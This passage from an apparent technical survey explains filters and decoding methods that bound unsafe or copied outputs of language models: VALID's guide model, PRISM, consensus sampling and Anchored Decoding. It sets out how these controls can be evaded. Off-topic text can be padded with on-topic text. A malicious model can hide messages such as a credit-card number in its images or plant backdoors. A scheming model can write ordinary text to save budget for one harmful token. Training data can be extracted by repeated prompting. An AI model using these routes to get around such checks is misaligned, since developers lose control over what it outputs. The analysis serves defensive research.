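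The anchor in VALID is a small language model called the *guide*. The developer trains it from scratch only on text about the permitted subject, so it assigns very low probability to advice on tax fraud. The guide scores the answer without receiving the user's prompt, so the odd characters in the prompt have no direct effect on the score.

### The acceptance rule and its proof

Write S(y | x) for the strong model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and G(y) for the guide's probability of the same answer with no prompt. VALID works as follows:

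1. The strong model draws an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The system returns y if log₂(S(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN.
3. Otherwise it draws again, up to T times in total, and abstains if every draw fails.

The threshold k is in bits per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With k = 2, the strong model can give each token up to four times the guide's probability on average.

Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt x,

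probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

If y fails the check for prompt x, the system cannot return it. If y passes, rearranging the check gives S(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where S(y | x) is the probability of drawing y. In both cases, a single draw returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The system makes at most T draws, so it returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

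The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same for every prompt, including ones written by an attacker. An attacker can look for a prompt that makes a particular answer more likely, but under VALID an answer that becomes too likely fails the check. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a prompt that tells the model to repeat "The cow drinks milk" makes that sentence very likely, which raises the likelihood ratio and can get the sentence rejected. Asking which animal drinks milk makes the sentence less likely than asking the model to repeat it, so it may pass. With one draw, the attacker's best possible prompt puts the strong model's probability of giving the answer exactly at the threshold, where it equals the bound.

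An ordinary ratio cap lacks this protection, because its anchor reads the prompt too.

### A worked example

Emde and colleagues illustrate the rule with constant probabilities per token. The strong model gives every token 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. For answers of ten tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1, the numbers are:

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
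|---|---|---|
| Strong model's probability | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Guide's probability | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Log ratio | 10 bits | 33.2 bits |
| Threshold kN | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Result | Returned | Rejected |
| Bound over all prompts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The bound on the on-topic answer is about a thousand times the probability the strong model gives it, so the answer is well within the bound. The bound on the off-topic answer is about one ten-thousandth of the strong model's probability. The system never returns the off-topic answer at this prompt. The bound matters for other prompts, where the strong model might give that answer a low enough probability for it to pass the filter.

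The threshold grows with the answer's length, N, because the log ratio does. In the example, each on-topic token adds 1 bit and each off-topic token adds 3.3 bits. A fixed threshold of 20 bits would reject on-topic answers longer than 20 tokens and accept off-topic answers of up to six tokens. Multiplying the threshold by N, which Emde and colleagues call *length normalization*, separates the two kinds of answer at any length.

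Length normalization also makes the cap on the whole answer much looser. With k = 2, a ten-token answer can be about a million times as likely as it is under the guide, and a 100-token answer about 10⁶⁰ times as likely. The bound on an answer's probability still falls with length as long as the guide's probability per token averages less than 2⁻ᵏ (0.25 here), because G(y) then shrinks faster than the cap grows.

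Another weakness is that the check applies only to the average, so on-topic text can offset off-topic text in the same answer. The ten-token off-topic answer in the example is 13.2 bits over its threshold. Each on-topic token adds 1 bit to the ratio and 2 bits to the threshold, so adding 14 tokens of ordinary on-topic text would get the whole passage accepted. Emde and colleagues consider a similar attack, in which the user tells the model to repeat a string to which the guide assigns high probability and then explain how to build a bomb. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker sees only whether an answer was accepted and the guide's training data contained nothing about bombs. But if ordinary medical text works as padding, the attacker may not need to know much about the guide.

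### The medical experiment

The main test used Llama-3-8B as the strong model and medicine as the permitted subject. The guide had 184 million parameters, about one-fortieth as many as Llama. Emde and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, and then on the strong model's own answers to PubMedQA questions. Training took about two hours on eight GPUs. For off-topic answers, they used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with the medical categories removed.

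Lowering k tightens the bounds but makes the filter reject more good answers. The filter separated the two datasets best at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of medical ones. That threshold lets the strong model give each token about 41 times the guide's probability on average. It probably has to be this high partly because the guide scores each answer without the question as input.

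When k was low enough to reject 10% of medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median off-topic answer, the bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the strong model assigned to that answer when asked the ordinary question.

A developer would probably choose a bound ε first, then lower k until every answer in a sample of off-topic text had a bound of at most ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a single draw, the filter rejected 15% of medical answers.

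Emde and colleagues also measured how much the filter lowers accuracy on the PubMedQA benchmark. They counted a question as correct only if the strong model chose the right option and the filter accepted the dataset's own written answer.

| Largest bound allowed on any sampled off-topic answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No filter | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the system loses about a third of the questions that the strong model gets right. The loss may be larger on other kinds of medical text. On the medical parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the score was 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% at ε = 1, a bound that guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Emde and colleagues describe these results as mixed. The guide may have learned the style of PubMedQA as much as it learned medicine.

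Drawing up to five answers from the strong model instead of one roughly halved the false rejections for k above 2, and it multiplies the bound by only five. This doesn't help if the strong model writes nearly the same answer every time.

The guide doesn't have to be good at the task, because it only has to predict the permitted kind of text better than other text. On a toy problem about sorting characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid answers 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the larger general model. Emde and colleagues also compared three sizes of medical guide, including ones with 27 million and 60 million parameters. With k set to reject 10% of medical answers, the median bound was lower than the strong model's own probability by 24 orders of magnitude with the smallest guide, 35 with the middle one and 33 with the largest. The researchers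 suspect that the largest had begun to overfit its limited training data. A wide capability gap is therefore less of a problem for this filter than for a cap on the quality of the strong model's work.

### A bound on each answer is not a bound on all of them

VALID's certificate applies to one forbidden answer at a time. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, and they suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any particular forbidden answer would appear at most about once every three years. But for a million forbidden answers, each with that limit, the combined limit is about 315,000 appearances a year, and a plan for tax fraud can be worded in far more than a million ways.

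To limit the chance of *any* forbidden answer, the developer would have to add up the bounds. For answers of N tokens, this gives

probability of any forbidden answer ≤ 2^(kN) × T × (guide's total probability of forbidden answers).

This inequality applies to a ratio cap of 2^(kN) × T. With k = 2, N = 100 and T = 1, the limit falls below 1 only if the guide's total probability of giving a forbidden answer is below about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which no amount of testing could show. Emde and colleagues call the sum over forbidden answers intractable, because the number of such answers grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the whole set precisely. They instead report the largest bound on any single answer in a finite sample.

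A bound on the probability of each single answer may do little to limit how often a system gives harmful answers. Suppose a filter has no guide and returns an answer whenever the strong model's own probability for it is at most 10⁻¹⁰. With one draw, the system returns any particular answer with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰ at every prompt, so every answer meets the 10⁻¹⁰ certificate. But a 100-token answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so nearly all long answers would pass the filter, including plans for tax fraud. The system could give such a plan to everyone who asked, in different words each time, without violating the certificate.

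VALID does much better than this in practice because its guide distinguishes medical text from other text. The best evidence for this is the 99% of off-topic answers that VALID rejected, rather than the size of its bounds. The 99% figure comes from ordinary questions, not attacks.

### Why the filter can't tell true from false

The guide's probability for an answer reflects how closely the answer resembles the guide's training text, and a false medical claim can resemble that text as closely as a true one. Suppose a 50-token answer states that a drug increases the risk of stroke, when the drug actually reduces it. If the guide assigns "reduces" four times the probability of "increases" at that point and the other probabilities stay the same, the error adds 2 bits to the log ratio. At k = 5.35, the threshold for the whole answer is about 268 bits, so an error of this size would almost never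 determine whether the answer passes the filter.

Because the guide model judges answers without seeing the prompt, it can also accept answers to off-topic questions. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax advice chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a tax report. The same answer would pass if the question were how often to shower. They suggest training the strong model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the guide would see the word "shower". That would help with off-topic questions, but not with false answers to questions on the permitted subject. They conclude that VALID is probably incapable of "*aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it".

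### Replacing the guide with a pretrained model

A guide trained from scratch on one subject models general language poorly. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) replaced it with Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, in a method they call PRISM. A general model isn't a useful guide without further training because it also gives high probability to off-topic text, so they trained it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones, and compared four training objectives.

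Two objectives worked best. One, based on *gradient ascent*, raises the guide's probability for medical answers and lowers it for off-topic ones, and the guide remains a language model. The other adds a new output to the network and trains it as a *classifier*, which gives each answer a single score for how likely it is to be on topic. The remaining two objectives keep the guide closer to its starting point, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is why they did less well.

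The table compares three guides and the untrained Llama model. The first column gives the AUROC for detecting off-topic conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot use that was not in the training data. The second gives the AUROC for detecting false medical answers. The last two give PubMedQA scores at two certificate levels. The unfiltered model scored 72.5% on PubMedQA.

| Guide | Off-topic chats | False medical answers | Score at 10⁻⁵ | Score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
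|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 0.19 | 0.84 | – | – |
| VALID's guide | 0.97 | 0.80 | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.996 | 0.84 | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, classifier | 0.999 | 0.92 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID's scores here are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported, although Zhang and colleagues used the published guide. This may be because the certificate depends on the worst answer in the off-topic sample. A single off-topic answer to which the guide assigns an unusually high probability lowers k for every question, so a different sample can change the result greatly.

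Superficial changes to the questions also affected VALID's guide more than the classifier. The guide's AUROC on mathematics questions fell from 0.98 to 0.91 when Zhang and colleagues presented the mathematics as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. The classifier scored 1.0 on both versions.

For the test on false answers, Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct PubMedQA answers and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write convincing explanations for the wrong ones. The untrained Llama guide did better than VALID's, which suggests that general pretraining helps a model recognize false claims. The classifier's 0.92 is harder to interpret because about two-thirds of its off-topic training examples were chatbot output. It may have learned to treat machine-written text as off-topic, and the false answers were also machine-written. This would also explain why the classifier wrongly rejected 0.1%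 of genuine medical answers from the dataset but 8.6% of those written by the strong model.

### Whether a classifier still gives a probability bound

VALID's proof requires only that the guide's score be positive and independent of the prompt. If a developer turns the classifier's output into a positive number and uses it in place of G(y), the inequality for each answer still holds.

A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible answers, so its total for the forbidden ones is a probability, which a developer can try to estimate by sampling or argue from the training data. A classifier's scores have no fixed total, and a classifier can give a score of 0.01 to each of a trillion forbidden answers, so a developer can't use the scores to calculate the chance that the system returns a forbidden answer. With a classifier, the quantity that the filter compares with its threshold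 also isn't a likelihood ratio, so the argument for ratio caps doesn't apply.

This may explain why the classifier's PubMedQA score was the same at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. If G(y) were a real probability distribution, it would be remarkable to make the certificate 100,000 times stricter without lowering the PubMedQA score. With an arbitrary score, the unchanged result may show only that long answers easily meet a bound on single answers, as they did in the filter without a guide. The classifier is better understood as a test of whether an answer is on topic, and it clearly beats VALID at this.

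The gradient-ascent guide is still a probability distribution, so VALID's bound holds in full. But one reason to trust VALID's original guide was that it had been trained only on text about its subject. The gradient-ascent guide starts from a model pretrained on much of the web, and the later training lowers the probability of forbidden text only where that text resembles the off-topic examples.

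### Consensus sampling

To use VALID, a developer has to know which model to trust. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) remove that requirement with *consensus sampling*, which combines several models when the developer believes that some of them are safe but can't tell which. Like VALID, the method builds on near access-freeness, the copyright criterion of Vyas and colleagues.

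Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with harms that inspection cannot catch. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program, so that provably no efficient test of the output can detect it. Comparing probabilities can still reveal it, because the model that hid the message gives its own image a much higher probability than an honest model would.

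Suppose there are m models, and the developer assumes that at least s of them are safe. In each round:

1. The system picks one of the models at random and draws an answer y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the m models gives to y.
3. It returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all m.

If it has not returned anything after R rounds, it abstains.

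The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all m probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest. That can't be more than the average over any other choice of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over every answer in an unsafe set U, and then over R rounds, gives

probability of an unsafe answer ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safest models).

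This limits the whole unsafe set at once, which VALID's certificate does not. The developer doesn't need to define U, and the bound holds whatever the other m − s models do.

### Two models, and the price of abstention

With two models and s = 1, the chance that a round returns y is the smaller of the two models' probabilities for y. In the earlier question with three possible answers, a round returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that a round returns any answer is therefore 0.7, the overlap between the two distributions, and the chance that it returns nothing is 0.3. With no limit on rounds, the system's answers would follow the same distribution as those of Conformal Policy Control with a nominal cap of B = 1.

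The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the overlap. With Z = 0.2 and R = 10, it abstains on about 11% of requests.

| Rounds R | General limit on risk, relative to the safer model | Exact limit at overlap 0.2 | Abstention at overlap 0.2 | Abstention at overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 64% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 11% | 0.0006% |
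| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 1.2% | Almost zero |

Allowing more rounds reduces abstentions but raises the limit on risk. With R rounds and an overlap of Z, an unsafe answer can be at most (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z times as likely as under the safer model. This factor never exceeds 1/Z, so at an overlap of 0.2 an unsafe answer can be at most five times as likely, however many rounds the developer allows. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method achieves both less abstention and a lower worst-case limit on risk.

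With only two models, a malicious one can't break the risk bound, but it can make the system always abstain. It does this by giving all its probability to answers the other model would never write, which reduces their overlap to zero. Preventing this requires a majority of safe models that overlap with one another. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 35% at R = 10, whatever the third model does.

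The same mathematics limits how much a malicious model can communicate. Its influence is equivalent to seeing R answers drawn from the safe models and either choosing one or forcing an abstention. This choice among R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or about 3.5 bits at R = 10. The limit applies to each response, so a model could still leak a long message over many requests.

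All the models receive the same prompt, so consensus sampling gives little protection against a jailbreak that works on all of them. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be more useful against back doors, because an attacker would have to plant the same back door in enough models to leave fewer than s safe.

### An experiment with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, they used three sources, two of which were ordinary copies of the model. The third used a published technique to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images.

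Picking a source at random would return an altered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none in 30 trials at any setting from R = 1 to R = 4, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 12%. The system abstained on 37% of the prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and 0% at R = 4.

The conditions were unusually favorable. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the malicious source was as easy as possible to spot because it gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to every other. In theory, abstention rates under these conditions should be about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the results are consistent with that, given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the method behaves as predicted.

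Separately developed models are less likely to share flaws, but their output distributions may also overlap very little on long texts. Overlap is easier to get when the range of answers is narrow, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model could also help, because it is unlikely to be able to hide messages or subtle flaws. Several large models would each write a short hint, the small model would use the hints to write the answer, and the large models would check whether the answer was valid. The final texts would all come from the small model's distribution, so they should overlap more. Kalai and colleagues have not tested this.

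### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes *reliable consensus sampling*, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support from the models that give it the highest probabilities. This fallback adds a term to the risk bound, equal to the chance of reaching the fallback, (1 − Z)ᴿ, times the chance that it returns an unsafe answer. With an overlap of Z = 0.2 and R = 10, the fallback handles 11% of requests. The extra term is negligible only if the fallback is rare, which requires a large overlap or a high R.

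In experiments with simulated unsafe models, the abstention rate fell from 76% to zero, and the share of requests answered by a safe model rose from 13% to 77%. But the share answered by an unsafe model also rose, from about 12% to about 23%. The original method did better for a developer who mainly wants to avoid unsafe answers.

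## Decoding from a large model within a budget set by a small one

A filter on complete answers discards the strong model's whole answer if it fails. Mixing the two models' probabilities at each token instead steers the text as it is written, so the system always produces an answer. The guarantee is then usually a KL budget rather than a ratio cap. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for copyright, where the trusted model is one that was not trained on the protected work.

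### Near access-freeness

In the United States, a copyright holder who sues over copying has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed. Vyas and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on probabilities, which they call *near access-freeness*. For every copyrighted work C in the training data, the developer names a safe model that trained without C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work,

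divergence from the model to the safe model for C ≤ k bits.

The definition works with more than one measure of divergence. If the developer uses the largest log likelihood ratio, the condition caps the likelihood ratio at 2ᵏ. If the developer uses KL divergence, the condition limits it to k bits.

The condition restricts only what the model writes, so a model could store whole novels in its weights and still satisfy it, provided it never reproduces them. This makes the condition weaker than *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one training example can change the trained model. Vyas and colleagues consider the weaker standard appropriate for copyright because a few bits are too little to be copyrighted, even though leaking a few bits can violate privacy by revealing a medical diagnosis.

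Training a separate safe model for each work would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models has never seen it, so a combined model that stays close to both is close to a safe one. One way to combine them is to take the geometric mean, which multiplies the two probabilities for each output, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model recites its own memorized text half the time and otherwise writes the same ordinary prose as the other. Each memorized text has zero probability under the other model, so the geometric mean is also zero and the combined model writes only the ordinary prose. Its divergence from either model is one bit.

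As a measurement, k has problems. Computing it exactly for whole texts means summing over every possible text, so *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from samples. It also depends on the choice of safe model, and a company that can afford a better one can report a smaller k. The paper puts the values that Vyas and colleagues achieved at between about 10 and 1,000. As caps on the probability ratio, these values allow an output to become about a thousand times as likely at the low end and 10³⁰¹ times at the high end.

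### Mixing two models one token at a time

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a single safe model, called the anchor, for all works. The anchor is a small language model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The strong model is an ordinary large language model that may have memorized copyrighted books.

At each token, both models give a probability to every possible next token. Write A for the anchor's distribution and S for the strong model's. The method chooses the distribution P that

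minimizes KL(P ‖ S), subject to KL(P ‖ A) ≤ b,

where b is the budget for that token in nats. In words, P stays as close as possible to the strong model without going more than b nats from the anchor. If the strong model is already within b nats, P is simply the strong model's distribution. If b is zero, P is the anchor's. In between, the solution is a weighted geometric mean,

P(y) = A(y)¹⁻ʷ × S(y)ʷ / Z,

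where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The geometric mean comes from replacing the limit with a price. Suppose each nat of divergence from the anchor costs λ, and P minimizes KL(P ‖ S) + λ KL(P ‖ A). Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln P(y) = (ln S(y) + λ ln A(y)) / (1 + λ) + constant,

so the logarithm of P is a weighted average of the other two logarithms, with w = 1/(1 + λ). The divergence from the anchor rises steadily with w, and a short numerical search finds the weight that uses up exactly b nats.

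In the earlier question with three possible answers, the anchor gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the strong model gave 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With w = 0.5, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and takes the square root, which gives 0.529, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 0.929, gives a distribution of 0.570, 0.215 and 0.215, which is 0.063 nats from the anchor. A budget of 0.063 nats would therefore give w = 0.5.

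Memorized text produces much larger disagreements. Suppose the strong model is reproducing a novel and gives the next word a probability of 98%, while the anchor gives it 1%, and both models divide the remaining probability among the other words in the same proportions.

| Budget for this token | Weight w on the strong model | Probability of the memorized word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 nats | 0.39 | 22% |
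| 1.5 nats | 0.53 | 47% |
| 3 nats | 0.68 | 77% |
| 4.42 nats or more | 1 | 98% |

Lowering one word's probability to 47% gives little protection, but reciting a passage requires getting every word right. At 1.5 nats per word, the probability of producing ten such words in a row is about one in 1,700, compared with 82% under the strong model alone.

### Spreading the budget over an answer

Because likelihood ratios multiply from token to token, their logarithms add, and the KL divergence of a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If the divergence at token t never exceeds bₜ, whatever text came before, then

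KL divergence of the whole answer ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T.

A developer who wants a total budget of K nats over at most T tokens can therefore allow k = K/T nats per token. He et al. adjust this even allocation in two ways.

The method starts some answers with a smaller budget. The opening lines of a famous novel are more likely to trigger recitation than a request for a new story, and comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the prompt reveals this difference. The method computes the log likelihood ratio between the models for every token in the prompt and averages the five largest positive values. It subtracts this average, the *prefix debt*, from the budget before the answer begins.

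The other adjustment carries unspent budget forward. The two models often agree, for instance on the second half of a common phrase, and those tokens cost almost nothing. The allowance for token t is

bₜ = max(0, k × t − debt − nats already spent).

The table shows five tokens with k = 1.5 and a debt of 4 nats. The first and last are memorized words like the one above.

| Token | Released so far | Already spent | Allowance | Needed to follow the strong model | Spent |
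|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The anchor alone chooses the first two tokens, so the first memorized word keeps its 1% probability. By the fifth token, the unused budget is large enough to give a memorized word a probability of about 80%. The total never exceeds K, so both adjustments preserve the guarantee. Optimizing each token separately doesn't necessarily give the best distribution over whole answers, but finding that distribution would take far too much computation.

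### Six model pairs and sixteen novels

He et al. tested three strong models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. They paired each with two anchors, Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B, a new model they trained on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. All were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

Mixing two models' token probabilities requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Of the six pairs, only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 do. For the other five, the researchers converted each model's token probabilities into exact probabilities for the next byte (roughly one letter) and mixed those.

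To measure copying, they gave the models passages from 16 novels still under copyright and compared the continuations with the real text. They used six measures, which covered exact runs of copied words or letters as well as near-duplication. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the strong model's copying and the anchor's. The target was the anchor's level rather than zero because any two English texts share some short phrases. To measure quality, they had a language model rate the fluency of each continuation from 1 to 5, and they separately measured the share of claims in short biographies that were correct.

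The table shows results for TinyComma 1.8B with Llama 3.1 70B over answers of up to 200 tokens. The share of the gap closed is an average over the six measures.

| Nats per token (k) | Total budget K | Copying gap closed | Longest copied run, in words | Correct claims | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | – | 100% | 1.7 | 9% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 100% | 1.6 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99.9% | 1.7 | 24% | 3.5 |
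| 1.5 | 300 | 99.6% | 1.7 | 48% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 2.2 | 53% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 3.5 | 53% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 5.8 | 54% | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3,000 | 10% | 9.9 | 54% | 4.0 |
| Strong model alone | – | 0% | 10.7 | 52% | 4.0 |

In their summary, He and colleagues say their method closes up to 75% of the copying gap, but smaller budgets clearly close more. The 75% figure matches the threshold they chose for "high protection", which they used when comparing the quality of different methods. Among settings that met this threshold for this pair, Anchored Decoding got 53% of biographical claims right. The next best method, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model, got 44%. Instructing the strong model not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly helped, and the longest copied run still averaged 10 words.

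TinyComma adds only about 2.6% to the arithmetic for each token, and generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone. Mixing bytes took about 1.5 times as long, and computing the prefix debt raised the wait for the first byte from 0.19 to 3.6 seconds.

### What a weak anchor costs

A large disagreement between the models can mean that the strong model is reproducing a memorized book or that it has information the anchor lacks. The budget treats both cases the same. He and colleagues show this with a biography of the South Korean singer IU. TinyComma alone describes a male American singer who belongs to the Black Eyed Peas. At 0.5 nats per token, the mixture gives IU's correct date of birth but lists her birthplace as Los Angeles. At 1 nat, it describes her as South Korean and born in Seoul. Across the whole test, as the budget grew, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people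 and more slowly for obscure ones.

A better anchor reduces this loss of quality. With Qwen as the strong model and a budget of 0.1 nats per byte, replacing TinyComma with Comma 7B as the anchor raised fluency from 3.4 to 4.1 and the share of correct claims from 14% to 20%. Comma 7B is still far weaker than Qwen, but its predictions for ordinary prose differ from Qwen's less often than TinyComma's do, so less of the budget is used to make the text readable.

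### How much of the protection the theorem explains

A budget of K nats limits the chance of reproducing any particular passage. If q is the passage's probability under the anchor and p its probability under the mixture, the KL inequality implies, as before, that

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

This follows from expanding the logarithms in the inequality, dropping a nonnegative term, and replacing −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) with its maximum, ln 2.

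Suppose a novel contains a 200-token passage to which the anchor assigns an average log probability of −3 nats per token, or a probability of about 5% per token. If q is the anchor's probability for the whole passage, ln(1/q) is 600. A budget of 20 nats limits the chance of reproducing the passage to 20.7/600, or about 3%. A budget of 300 nats limits it to about 50%, and a budget of 600 nats or more sets no limit.

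These limits are far too weak to explain the measurements. At K = 300, the mixture could recite the passage half the time without violating the theorem, yet measured copying was almost as low as the anchor's. At K = 1,000, it could recite the passage every time, but the method still closed 80% of the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the algorithm enforces more than the theorem states. A KL budget limits an average, so it would allow a model to recite the whole passage with probability one half. Anchored Decoding keeps the running total within budget on *every* path the text might take, including the path that follows the passage. He and colleagues prove this as a step towards their theorem, which states only the bound on the average. On the passage's path, 1.5 nats per token limits each token to a probability of at most 70%. If the anchor gives all the passage's tokens the same probability,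 dividing the budget unevenly between them only lowers the probability of the full passage, which is therefore at most 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³¹.

He et al. also describe a variant that caps the likelihood ratio at each token instead of the KL divergence. It scales up the strong model's probabilities but holds any that reach the cap, so rescaling never loosens the cap, unlike in Conformal Policy Control. The logs of the per-token caps add up to K, so the likelihood ratio for the whole answer is at most eᴷ. In their tests, this variant balanced fluency and protection better than the KL version did, but balanced factual accuracy and protection less well.

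| Total budget K | KL theorem | KL budget enforced on every path | Ratio cap of eᴷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nats | 3% | 10⁻¹⁵³ | 10⁻²⁵² |
| 300 nats | 50% | 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| 1,000 nats | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The protection at large budgets probably comes from the timing of the budget, since the last row shows that even the stronger limits don't explain it. When the strong model copied, it usually began near the start of its answer, when little budget had been released and any prefix debt remained. One different word at that point can be enough to lead the text away from the novel. In a sample based on Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the mixture wrote an original continuation at 10 nats per token but reproduced the same stretch of the novel as the strong model at 15.

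A comparison of rules for using the budget supports this reading. One alternative to the method's own rule made the whole budget available at once, followed the strong model until the budget ran out, and then switched to the anchor. Another gave every token the same fixed allowance and carried no unused allowance forward. The theorem gives essentially the same limit for all three rules at a given K, but both alternatives had a worse trade-off between copying and quality. Most of the measured protection therefore comes from how memorized text behaves and how the method uses its budget, and little comes from the size of K.

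### Why short bad outputs get through

Copyright is an unusually easy case for a KL budget because the bad output is long. A 200-token passage has hundreds of nats of surprisal under the anchor, so even a generous budget is too small to allow all of it. A harmful action, however, may need only one or two tokens that are unlikely under the anchor.

A wrong value in a security setting might be a single token that the anchor would choose once in a million times. Choosing it with certainty uses 13.8 nats of the budget. If the budget grows by 1.5 nats per token and the unused part carries over, a strong model that agrees with the anchor for nine tokens can choose the bad token with certainty on the tenth. Without carryover, the limit of 1.5 nats would hold the probability of the bad token to about 14%. Carryover works well for novels because the strong model tends to recite early, but a strong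 model that was working against its developer could write ordinary text first to build up enough budget for the bad token.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the anchor TinyComma solved 1.8% and Llama solved 50.6%. At 1.5 nats per token, the setting that removed nearly all copying, the mixture solved 48.8%. The limit preserved almost all of the strong model's coding ability, but it also let the mixture regularly write programs that the anchor would almost never have written, and the budget does not distinguish a correct program from one with a back door.

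### A guarantee for one answer doesn't cover many

Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, so the budget resets with each request. If a passage had a 3.4% chance of appearing in each answer, the maximum under the theorem at K = 20, a user who asked 100 times would have about a 97% chance of getting it at least once.

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the problem goes deeper than repeated luck. His work includes two results about models that satisfy the definition:

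- A single prompt can be enough if it depends on the training data. There are training algorithms for which the combined model of Vyas and colleagues reproduces a work verbatim when the prompt describes only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.
- A series of prompts can recover the entire training set, however small k is. Each answer may reveal only a tiny amount, but the amounts add up.

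The first result doesn't contradict the theorem about the combined model, because the theorem's k varies with the prompt and becomes too large to give a useful bound on the prompts where the result holds. Anchored Decoding fixes K in advance for every prompt, so the first result doesn't apply to it. The second result holds for any fixed k, even when the safe model produces pure noise, so a per-answer budget alone can't rule out the same failure in Anchored Decoding.

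Both are existence proofs that use specially constructed models, and Aloni Cohen notes that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. He also discusses an experiment on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. An attacker queried a protected model repeatedly and kept the closest match to a target image. With the target's original caption as the prompt, the whole attack had a success rate of 13.6%, compared with 0.4% for one image. The protection they tested differed somewhat from the published algorithm, so Cohen treats the experiment as strong but not conclusive evidence of a weakness.

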